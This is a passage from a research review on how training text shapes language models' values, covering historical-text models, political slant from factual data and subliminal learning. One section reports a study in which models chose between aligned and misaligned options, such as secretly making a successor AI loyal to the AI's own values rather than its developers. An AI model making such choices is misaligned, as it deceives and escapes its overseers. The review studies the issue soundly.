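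Balancing a corpus on one question doesn't balance it on others. Vlahos and colleagues found that Wikipedia leaned to one side on social issues but not on economic ones, so a developer who checked only economics would have missed it. Balancing two sides also doesn't change what they agree on. Friedman and colleagues had GPT-4 write comments for and against standardised tests in university admissions, and both sides strongly agreed that admissions should be fair. That agreement may be harmless, but others have not been. A corpus with equal numbers of loyalist and radical newspapers from 1819 would be even-handed about the Manchester magistrates, but it would be nearly as one-sided as either set alone on whether women should vote, because few writers on either side thought they should.

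## Does a model take on the judgements in the text it learns from?

To predict newspaper articles from 1819 well, a model trained on them would have to learn that most writers of the time opposed votes for women. But it might learn this only as a fact about the writers, as a historian does, without opposing votes for women itself. If models learn every judgement in this way, a slanted corpus affects what they know about people's opinions but not how they judge or act. The correlation that Ceron and colleagues found between models' opinions and their corpora doesn't show whether they do.

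The objection is hard to test because everything a language model writes is a prediction. A sceptic can reply to anything it writes about votes for women that it is only predicting what somebody would say. A practical test is to check the model's default, meaning the opinion it gives when nobody has specified whose opinion they want, and the option it picks when it has to choose. A model that has adopted the view of 1819 will give that view when someone simply asks whether women should vote.

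### Models that have read only old text

Several teams have trained models from scratch on text written before a certain date. If training text shapes a model's judgements, these models should judge differently from models trained on modern text.

The largest is Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The team chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. They also trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on modern web pages.

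*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights that learned from 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of them from books in Harvard's library. Economic historians in Zurich have built Ranke-4B, a family of smaller models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. Comparing the Ranke-4B models could show how another decade of text changes a model's judgements.

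Hardly anyone has measured these models' attitudes. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that models like their Ranke-4B reproduce the "normative judgments" of their period more reliably than modern models do, but they give no figures. Luo and colleagues designed their tests to check what TypewriterLM can do and whether it knows of events after 1913, not what it approves of. Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with its twin on language, arithmetic and general knowledge, but not on moral questions.

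### Spanking, contraception and married women's jobs

One exception comes from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether talking to Talkie would weaken people's belief that morals have declined. To prepare, the researchers turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", and had Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete each one many times with a verdict and a reason. Talkie's completions described spanking as "justifiable" because it prevents the child from doing worse, and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful".

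The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve topics, which also included contraception, paid work for married women, and women in high political office. The sentences don't specify whose opinion to give, so the completions are evidence about the models' defaults.

The figure overstates how much the models disagree in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, some of them from survey questions on which public opinion has moved furthest. They also restricted GPT-5.5 to two verdicts, because it had avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trials. GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size and fine-tuning as well as in its corpus, and Yakura and colleagues point out that Talkie's modern twin would make a closer comparison.

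They also compared Talkie's usual verdict on eight of the topics with the oldest available Gallup poll on each, and it matched the majority on five. Random guessing would match at least five out of eight more than a third of the time. The polls began in the mid-1930s and some date from the 1960s, so part of the mismatch may come from people changing their minds after 1930. Talkie's default opinions differ from a current model's on many contested topics, but we have little evidence that they match what people thought in 1930.

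The rest of the evidence is anecdotal. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack criticise Talkie and print a conversation in which someone asks whether it would let a black professor teach its child. Talkie answers that it wouldn't, and that black and white people should be kept separate. People in Yakura and colleagues' experiment often pointed out that Talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted it when judging particular groups. These users were asking what Talkie itself thought, so its answers count as adopting a view by the definition used here. But we can't tell from a handful of conversations how often Talkie answers this way.

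What a model writes can depend heavily on the prompt. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both models continued it as an antisemitic newspaper column. The smaller one produced a stock villain of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study, with invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. But when the prompt was "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. *Wieszcz-XIX* acknowledges that the first prompt names the topic, so the result shows only that a user can elicit this kind of writing. Nearly any newspaper reader of the period could have predicted such a column, even one who hated it, so a model's ability to produce one doesn't show that it shares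 the column's judgements.

### How later values get into an old model

Even someone who measured these models' attitudes well would find it hard to tell which attitudes came from the old text, because some modern writing always gets into the corpus. Levine and colleagues list misdated files and old books with new introductions and footnotes as sources of it. They wrote a program to filter this material out, but it missed some, and Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and notes about donors from TypewriterLM's corpus. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still writes "Digitized by Google".

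An introduction can add many value judgements to a book, whereas a library stamp adds hardly any. A modern editor who reissues a slave-owner's memoir will probably condemn him in the first few pages, and a model trained on those pages learns a judgement that the memoir's original readers never saw.

Fine-tuning probably matters more. It requires example answers, and nobody before 1931 wrote any for chatbots. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned Talkie in three stages:

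1. They made questions and answers out of old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables.
2. They had Talkie answer a range of new requests, and trained it towards the answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored highly for following instructions. Its average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
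3. They trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Talkie's developers concede that using a modern model, Claude, as the judge in training inevitably makes Talkie behave in ways that don't belong to its period. After this training, a smaller version answered in bulleted lists. Claude was scoring how well Talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but a judge biased against bigoted answers could easily score them lower without being asked to.

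The etiquette manuals may have the opposite effect. They are almost entirely normative, since their purpose is to tell people how to behave. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, argues in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that they shifted its conversation to an earlier period. The pretrained model has a good knowledge of the 1920s, he writes, but the chatbot sounds like someone in a late Victorian parlour. When Talkie expresses disapproval, a user can't tell whether it comes from the 260 billion tokens of print or from the much smaller set of etiquette manuals.

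Luo and colleagues took more care with TypewriterLM, limiting each answer in their fine-tuning data to words from the old passage it is based on, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". But modern models wrote some of the questions and chose which answers were good enough to keep, so modern standards can enter the data through that selection, much as a quality filter's standards do.

### Seven decades of bestsellers

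Another way to test the effect of a corpus is to fine-tune copies of one finished model on different books. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, did this with 593 novels, mostly bestsellers, published between 1950 and 2019. They trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, on the novels of each decade. They gave each copy openings such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", collected 50 continuations of each opening, and had GPT-4 sort the continuations by the kind of person described.

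| Novels from | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man | Mathematician is Black | Person who defaces a monument is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 6% | 48% |

(The rows don't cover every answer, because many continuations fitted none of the categories.)

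The copies differ only in the novels they trained on, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the novels. The fall in the share of Black mathematicians from 28% to 6% is that large, but many of the smaller changes aren't. Madhusudan and colleagues link the rise in the share of Muslim vandals from 26% to 38% in the 2000s to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the rise is six answers out of 50, and the copy trained on novels from the 1980s was already at 36%.

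They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini and with Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. After fine-tuning, the three models produced similar results. For example, between 69% and 73% of their nurses were women, and about half of their CEOs were men. This fits the researchers' view that the books were the main cause, though the models may already have had similar stereotypes before fine-tuning.

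The study shows that training on a few dozen novels can change whether a model makes a character a man or a woman when the prompt doesn't specify. It doesn't show that the model adopted the judgement that women are unfit to run companies. The researchers had trained the copies to continue novels, and a copy that makes the CEO a man may only be predicting what a 1950s novelist would write. Still, such a default can have the same effect as a judgement. If a company used the model to pick likely executives from job applications, women would lose out even though the novels contained no statement that they should.

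### Writing like a Victorian without being one

If a model had to adopt a period's values to predict its writing, modern models should be bad at it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies who is supposed to be answering. In one, the model has to say how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have put it in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay wrote about the subject. A government report of 1882 credits Macaulay, so a model that does the same is giving a view from the period that isn't Basu's.

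The researchers first compared the probability each model gave to the authentic answer with the probability it gave to several wrong ones. Talkie did best. On questions that call for a passage in the voice of a particular person or publication, it rated the authentic answer most probable 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its modern twin. Some of this advantage comes from style, because a model trained mostly on web pages gives old-fashioned prose a low probability.

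Then they had the models write their own answers and scored these on a scale where authentic passages average 90. On the same kind of question, the chatbot version of Talkie scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. GPT-5.6 is far more capable, so the gap doesn't mean that training on old text is a handicap. But GPT-5.6's higher score is good evidence that a model can represent the judgements of a period without defaulting to them. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, the wrong description of the speaker, its score on these questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it was evidently adjusting its answers to the description.

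Underwood and colleagues found that even the best models still exaggerate how old prose differs from modern norms, for example by making female characters too pious. The models seem to have learned a mix of what people thought in the 1880s and what people now think the 1880s were like.

None of these models represents the whole population of its period, because most people never published anything. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, the answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. Talkie's developers didn't want to train bigotry out of it because that would unfairly skew the model, but Polay and colleagues reply that choosing easily available print had already skewed it. Talkie is a better source on what employers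 thought of mill-workers in 1860 than on what mill-workers thought of their employers.

### Text about AI

The old newspapers describe people, and a language model has no particular reason to apply those descriptions to itself. It does have a reason to apply text about AI to itself, because developers tell the finished model that it is an AI. The web has many films, novels and technical papers in which AIs deceive their makers.

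Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model behave worse. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the material about AI. The first model got the ordinary corpus. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the text. For the other two, they kept the ordinary corpus and added invented documents amounting to about 1% of it, such as news reports, lectures, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

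They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two options. One option was misaligned, meaning that the AI would be working against its developers' intentions. In one situation, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Some questions were drawn from articles, and the invented documents covered similar situations. Others were drawn from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for those, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

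| Material about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a far larger effect than those about bad behaviour, and this effect carried over to the new questions. A model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so even after thousands of bad examples for each question, the third model showed no overall preference for misbehaving. The researchers trained each model only once, so the difference between 45% and 51% may not mean much.

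The effect persisted after fine-tuning. When all four models had received the same further training and been told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with the ordinary corpus made the misaligned choice 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples also did better than the one with the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

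Small models can answer these multiple-choice questions without being able to carry out any of the plans. In training, the model probably learned only what AIs usually do in such situations, as it might learn what magistrates usually do. But once someone tells the model that it is the AI and asks it to choose, its prediction of what the AI would do is its choice. The robot in Russell's coffee example stays safe because it attributes the wish for coffee to a human, whereas this model attributes the conduct to an AI assistant, the role its developers have given it.

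Tice and colleagues varied what the AIs in their documents did, but not whether the documents approved of it, so their experiment doesn't show whether the approval matters. A report that an AI let its developers shut it down can be purely descriptive, while a story that admires the AI for this makes a value judgement. If plain reports have the same effect as admiring stories, deleting every value judgement from a corpus wouldn't stop it from shaping an AI's conduct.

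### One model, many characters

Many researchers explain these results by saying that pretraining teaches a model to write as any of a huge number of characters, and that later training selects one of them. In 2026 Anthropic published a version of this account under the name "persona selection model". The idea can be written as a sum over characters:

P(next word) = Σ P(character | text so far) × P(next word | character, text so far)

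Suppose a corpus contained only two kinds of writer on Peterloo. Radicals wrote 30% of the text and called the event a "massacre" 80% of the time. Loyalists wrote the other 70% and used the word 5% of the time.

- With nothing else to go on, the model gives "massacre" a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.28.
- Suppose the prompt begins with praise for the magistrates, which a loyalist is nine times as likely to write. The probability that the writer is a radical drops to about 0.05, and the probability of "massacre" to about 0.08.
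- If developers fine-tune the model until it gives the radical a weight of 0.95 whenever someone asks it a question, the probability of "massacre" rises to about 0.76.

In this example, the model represents both views before and after fine-tuning. The proportions of the two views in the corpus determine its initial default, which fine-tuning can change without removing the loyalist's view. This is why the objection at the start of the section seemed only partly right. Pretraining does teach a model judgements as facts about writers, but those facts also determine what it writes when no writer is specified.

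In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, researchers had an early GPT-3, which OpenAI had hardly fine-tuned, summarise laws, speeches and works of philosophy from different cultures. The model's summary of Australia's firearms policy described it as a threat to liberty. That judgement was not in the source text, and the model presumably defaulted to it because so much of the writing about gun laws in its training data was American.

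The account also predicts that a model trained to show some of a character's traits will pick up others. Levine and colleagues used the etiquette manuals to teach Talkie how to hold a conversation, and according to Breen it also took on a Victorian character. This may explain why fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers, even accurate ones, can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. When developers ask a model to be an "AI assistant", its behaviour depends partly on what the corpus has taught it about AI assistants. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when asked to play a given character.

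The account is hard to refute, though, because one can describe almost any behaviour as belonging to some character. A real model has no list of characters where one could look up how probable each one is. The account also didn't obviously predict that the model trained on bad examples would come out of fine-tuning better than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. If bad examples make the treacherous AI a more probable character, one would expect later training to have more trouble getting rid of it.

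### Raising a model

If values inevitably come with the text, developers could choose which ones to put into the corpus. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose this in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, instead of the current practice of building a capable model first and adjusting its values afterwards. They think such adjustments are superficial and that users can get around them with clever prompts.

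Some researchers think pretraining produces a "mixture of personas" because the text comes from countless authors and none of them is the model. They would rewrite the corpus as the experience of a single narrator. For example, the model would read "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" before the text of the novel. Facts would come with a setting and a moral. The narrator would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land, or read about a scientist who faked data and reflect on how one lie led to others. The material would run from simple to difficult, with definitions of honesty early on and dilemmas in law and medicine much later. Existing language models would do the rewriting because there is too much text for people to rewrite.

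Bengio wants to separate a system's knowledge from its goals as completely as possible. Aydin and colleagues instead want a model whose knowledge, skills and values are so entangled that nobody can remove the values and keep the rest. That would make the model harder to corrupt, but also harder to correct if its developers had chosen bad values. They admit that such a model might not adapt easily to new purposes, and that developers would have to commit to a set of values before training began.

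They offer the idea as something to consider and report no experiments. Tice and colleagues' results support part of it, because adding about 1% of well-chosen text made a large difference that lasted through fine-tuning. The results give less support to the claim that values must be there from the first token. When the good examples were added only in the last 1% of pretraining, the fine-tuned model made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Adding them late took about a tenth as many invented documents, and a developer could do it with an existing model.

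The rewriting would also spread one model's slant much more widely. A corpus now contains the judgements of millions of writers who disagree with each other. In a raised model's corpus, a single narrator would comment on all of them, with opinions that came from whichever language model did the rewriting. If that model tended to describe the Manchester magistrates' conduct as reasonable, the narrator might do the same at the end of every book on Peterloo.

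## Does training only on true statements remove the slant?

A developer who followed Aydin and colleagues' plan would have to choose the narrator's opinions. Training only on true statements might seem safer, because any remaining slant would seem to come from the world and not from the developer.

The imaginary corpus of accurate reports about violent crowds suggests that training only on true statements wouldn't remove the slant. Researchers have tried versions of this approach on real models, but only in fine-tuning, where the datasets are small enough to check. Those models had been trained on a large part of the web before they were fine-tuned on the selected facts.

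### Reward models trained on facts

An early test used reward models. A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to give a piece of text a single score. It does much of the grading in reinforcement learning, because people can't grade millions of answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and adjust its weights so that the better one scores higher. The usual penalty for a pair is

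log(1 + e^(worse score − better score)).

If the two scores are equal, the penalty is about 0.69. If the better answer leads by 3 points, it is about 0.05.

Normally the "better" answer is the one people preferred. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used true and false answers instead. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning moves models to the left, but developers fine-tune for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness all at once, so nobody knew which of these was responsible. The team first tested three public reward models trained on people's preferences, and all three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Since the people who supplied the preferences may have leaned left themselves, the team then trained its own reward models on four sets of facts:

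- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from language models.
- SciQ, a set of science questions.
- FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia.
- About 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

According to MIT News' *Study*, one true statement was that the British Museum is in London, and one false statement was that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

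The researchers searched all four sets for political content. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. They then trained Pythia models of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights) on each set. They ran each of the twelve combinations five times, with different random splits of the data.

To test for slant, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with model size.

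The slant also varied by topic. The table shows the study's overall effect and the effect for each topic. The scores have no natural unit, so only comparisons between topics are meaningful.

| Topic | Side with the higher average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Left | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | Left | 0.11 |
| Immigration | Left | 0.10 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
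| Health care | Right | 0.02 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |

### Why would facts about museums favour one side?

Most of the test statements aren't factual claims. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide. Truths about museums and rivers can't entail either statement, because by Hume's law facts alone don't entail what should be done. The models must have scored these statements by some resemblance to the true and false ones in their training data.

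The resemblance between false statements and right-leaning ones could be in the wording. If "not" were more common in both, a model that learned to score "not" lower would lean left even if it had learned nothing about politics. To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler program that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, but its results on the other three datasets were not clearly related to those of the language models. Wording may therefore explain the lean for one dataset, but probably not for the other three.

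Another possibility is that the truth itself favours the left. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model will contradict people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such people are more common on the far right. Developers define harmlessness in terms of preventing harm and unfairness, which liberals stress, and leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives also value.

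Hagendorff is surely right that some factual disputes have a political side, but this doesn't explain the table very well. The models leaned about three times as far left on labour unions as on climate change, although there is no scientific consensus that workers should join unions, and they leaned right on the death penalty. Hagendorff's point about harmlessness concerns values that developers put in deliberately, which Fulay and colleagues meant their facts to exclude.

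A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. People who write accurately about science may also tend to hold left-wing views on other subjects. A model could learn this correlation from the web and associate left-wing opinions with reliable writers, even on questions that facts can't settle. It would have learned this lean during pretraining, before anyone trained it on the list of facts.

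*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that reward models can get preferences this way. The researchers had ten public reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to rank words about achievement and independence, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models they were built on.

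Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. The gap between the two groups narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Fulay and colleagues' machine-written set contained only about 4,000 statements, so it could hardly have overwritten what Pythia had learned in pretraining. However, Christian and colleagues did not measure political slant, so their result shows only that reward models can inherit traits from the pretrained models they are built on.

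In a more recent study, *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to estimate from a model's internal numbers whether the model represented a statement as true. The training statements came from Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects. For example, a true statement described *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science fiction film, and a false version described it as a romantic comedy. They then applied the probes to 360 disputed claims about subjects such as election fraud and the COVID-19 pandemic.

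In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, the main probe gave the typical liberal claim an 86% chance of being true when the prompt didn't mention politics. When the researchers told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the figure fell well below 50%, with the same claims and the same probe. The probe was still about as accurate on ordinary facts. So the probe, trained on facts about films, had partly learned to detect what the model's current character would accept as true, which fits the persona account.

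The facts still limited what the persona could change. Even when playing a conservative, the model treated many conservative claims as false and rarely denied climate change. Some of its default lean towards liberal claims is accuracy, since some of the disputed claims are false, such as the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in 2020.

The lean that Fulay and colleagues found probably comes mainly from associations learned in pretraining, and partly, on subjects like climate, from real differences in accuracy. Both explanations fit the larger models' stronger lean, because a larger model learns more facts and more associations. The pretraining explanation also fits Ceron and colleagues' finding that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in Pythia's corpus. However, Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained models tended to lean right until developers fine-tuned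 them, and Hagendorff attributes the lean to fine-tuning.

These Pythia models were small even for 2024, and today's chatbots go through much more training. In a 2026 Washington Post test, most leading chatbots still took left-leaning positions, including Grok, which xAI has presented as an alternative to "woke" models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the exception was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both perspectives 93% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the test limited answers to 30 words. That limit leaves little room for the qualifications chatbots would normally add. Developers also train chatbots for much more than truthfulness, so the test can't isolate the effect of training on facts.

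Fulay and colleagues didn't test whether training on different true statements would have produced a different slant. Their four sets were similar because the facts came from an encyclopedia, science questions and language models, all of which favour the subjects that educated people like to write about. True statements about business failures under price controls might have pushed the scores the other way.

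### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, directly varied which true statements the data contained. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude answer each one three ways. One answer drew on right-leaning economists such as Milton Friedman, another on left-leaning ones such as Thomas Piketty, and the third was a balanced textbook answer. They told Claude to write dry academic prose and not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. They then checked that the answers were factually defensible and kept to economics.

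For example, one question is what the best tax base is. The right-leaning answer stresses that taxes on capital discourage investment and encourage avoidance. The left-leaning one stresses that capital is concentrated among the rich and that well-designed taxes can reach it. An economist could defend either answer with published evidence, so a fact-checker would have trouble rejecting only one. Both answers also recommend a policy, so these datasets contain some normative content, but their slant comes largely from which findings the answers include.

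The team fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, then asked the copies about subjects that weren't in the training data, such as criminal justice, the environment and medicine. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 (far right) to 1 (far left). The original model averaged about 0.58. Training on the right-leaning answers moved the average 0.19 to the right, and training on the left-leaning ones moved it 0.17 to the left. Replies on some everyday topics, such as food and holidays, shifted too, but replies to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

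GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the model being tested, but the result doesn't depend on that. Using three other models as judges gave nearly the same pattern, and so did multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. On an outside set of opinion questions, the shifts went in the same directions but were small.

The balanced answers also moved the model to the right of its starting point. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's defaults. But GPT-4.1 started to the left of the midpoint, so balanced answers might only have moved it towards the middle. Either way, the developer of a "balanced" dataset shouldn't expect it to leave the model's politics unchanged.

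Part of the effect may be shallow. When the researchers asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right" more often than the original model did, and those trained on left-leaning economics chose "left" more often. They also differed on "clockwise" and "starboard", but not on "east" and "west". Economic views give no reason to turn either way at a fork, so the fine-tuning had apparently strengthened a cluster of associated words along with the opinions.

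### Showing examples and training on them

The team also tried few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. They showed the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers and told it to continue with the same perspective and values on all topics.

On new economics questions, prompting the original model with five examples reproduced most of the shift that fine-tuning had caused. On other subjects the prompt produced a much smaller shift, though usually in the same direction. The original model evidently had the associations already, since five examples were enough to bring some of them out. Fine-tuning made them a stronger default. A developer could use such a prompt to quickly preview which way a dataset will push a model, but it will underestimate how far.

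The fine-tuned models sometimes gave extreme answers, usually to leading questions. Some models trained on right-leaning data endorsed claims about inborn differences in intelligence between races, and some trained on left-leaning data argued for political violence. Graham and colleagues had a judge score replies to two sets of prompts designed to draw out extreme views, from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme content).

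| Training data | Prompts for right-wing extremism | Prompts for left-wing extremism |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

These figures don't fit the simple explanation that right-leaning facts produce right-wing extremism. Training on balanced answers raised the right-wing score exactly as much as training on right-leaning ones, and the model trained on right-leaning answers scored slightly higher on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones. Much of the increase may come from training on confident academic prose, which could make a model more likely to argue for whatever position the question invites. The more moderate shifts across ordinary subjects are better evidence that a choice of facts can convey an ideology.

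The shifts depended partly on style. They became smaller when the team rewrote the economics answers in the friendly tone of a chatbot while keeping every argument. Graham and colleagues say in their slides that they don't know the mechanism, but that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of simply joining one political side.

Slanted data written by people had a similar effect. The researchers collected question-and-answer pages from American think tanks, 147 from the right and 92 from the left, and fine-tuned a model on each set. The right-leaning set moved the average 0.07 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved it 0.11 to the left. These pages were openly about policy, so this is a weaker test of whether innocuous facts can spread a slant, but it does show that the effect doesn't depend on text written by a language model.

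The effect was much smaller in Google's Gemma 3, with shifts of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary chatbot data roughly halved the left-leaning shift and removed most of the right-leaning one. Graham and colleagues chose the test subjects by hand and didn't test reasoning models or reinforcement learning. A few hundred answers at the end of training also get far more emphasis than they would in a corpus of trillions of tokens, where other writers would contradict them.

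### Accurate claims that sell supplements

The team wrote 50 replies from a seller of dietary supplements to make a dataset more like commercial work. Every claim had some research behind it, and every dose was within the studied range. But the replies stressed whatever favoured the product and usually ended by inviting the customer to buy. When a customer asks whether collagen helps dull skin, the seller says the effect is modest but real, then recommends the company's own powder.

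After training on these replies, GPT-4.1 pushed back less on dangerous ideas. The researchers gave it 40 prompts in which a user describes a delusion or a harmful plan, such as skipping chemotherapy. On a scale where 1 means the model fully pushes back, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In one case it approved of a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication.

Selective emphasis may not be the cause, because the replies also had a salesman's enthusiasm and the team didn't train a model on the same claims presented evenly. A model trained on right-leaning answers to practical finance questions, with no sales pitches, scored even lower, at 0.51.

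A set of answers about food safety comes closer to separating tone from truth. Claude answered 100 questions accurately in two styles, scientific prose and the voice of a wellness magazine. Training on the scientific version raised the pushback score to 0.82, while training on the wellness version lowered it to 0.58 and made the model much more credulous on health questions. But the content also differed. In a published example, the scientific answer discusses acidity and the growth rates of particular bacteria, while the wellness answer describes the speaker's kitchen habits and praises "wholesome" food. "Wholesome" is a thick term, so a developer who kept every accurate answer would also have kept some judgements.

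A fact-checker would pass nearly all of this material because its claims are accurate. To detect the slant, someone would have to compare what the answers emphasize with what they could have emphasized, and have a view about which emphasis is right.

Developers can instead train directly for even-handedness. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method that uses pairs of prompts from opposite political sides and rewards a model for answering both with a similar tone and equal helpfulness. Rewarding only a similar tone teaches the model to hedge and refuse, and rewarding only helpfulness teaches it to agree with whatever the user wants. Using both rewards reduced the slant. But the method doesn't reward truth, and Hagendorff points out that when one side has the facts wrong, a model that gives both sides equal weight looks neutral but is less honest.

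### Numbers from a model that loves cats

All these datasets contain words, and words have associations. In a more extreme experiment, the training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
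2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picks cats much more often than before training. A list of numbers contains no judgement about cats, so even a perfect filter for normative content would not have removed it.

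Nief and colleagues argue that this transfer depends on how the student is fine-tuned. Researchers often use a method called LoRA, which takes less computing power because it leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the add-on's changes can be. Before training, a student built on Alibaba's Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training with a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

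The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. The students had trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". When the researchers left this out of the test, the figure fell from 50% to about 13%. Switching the add-on off only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

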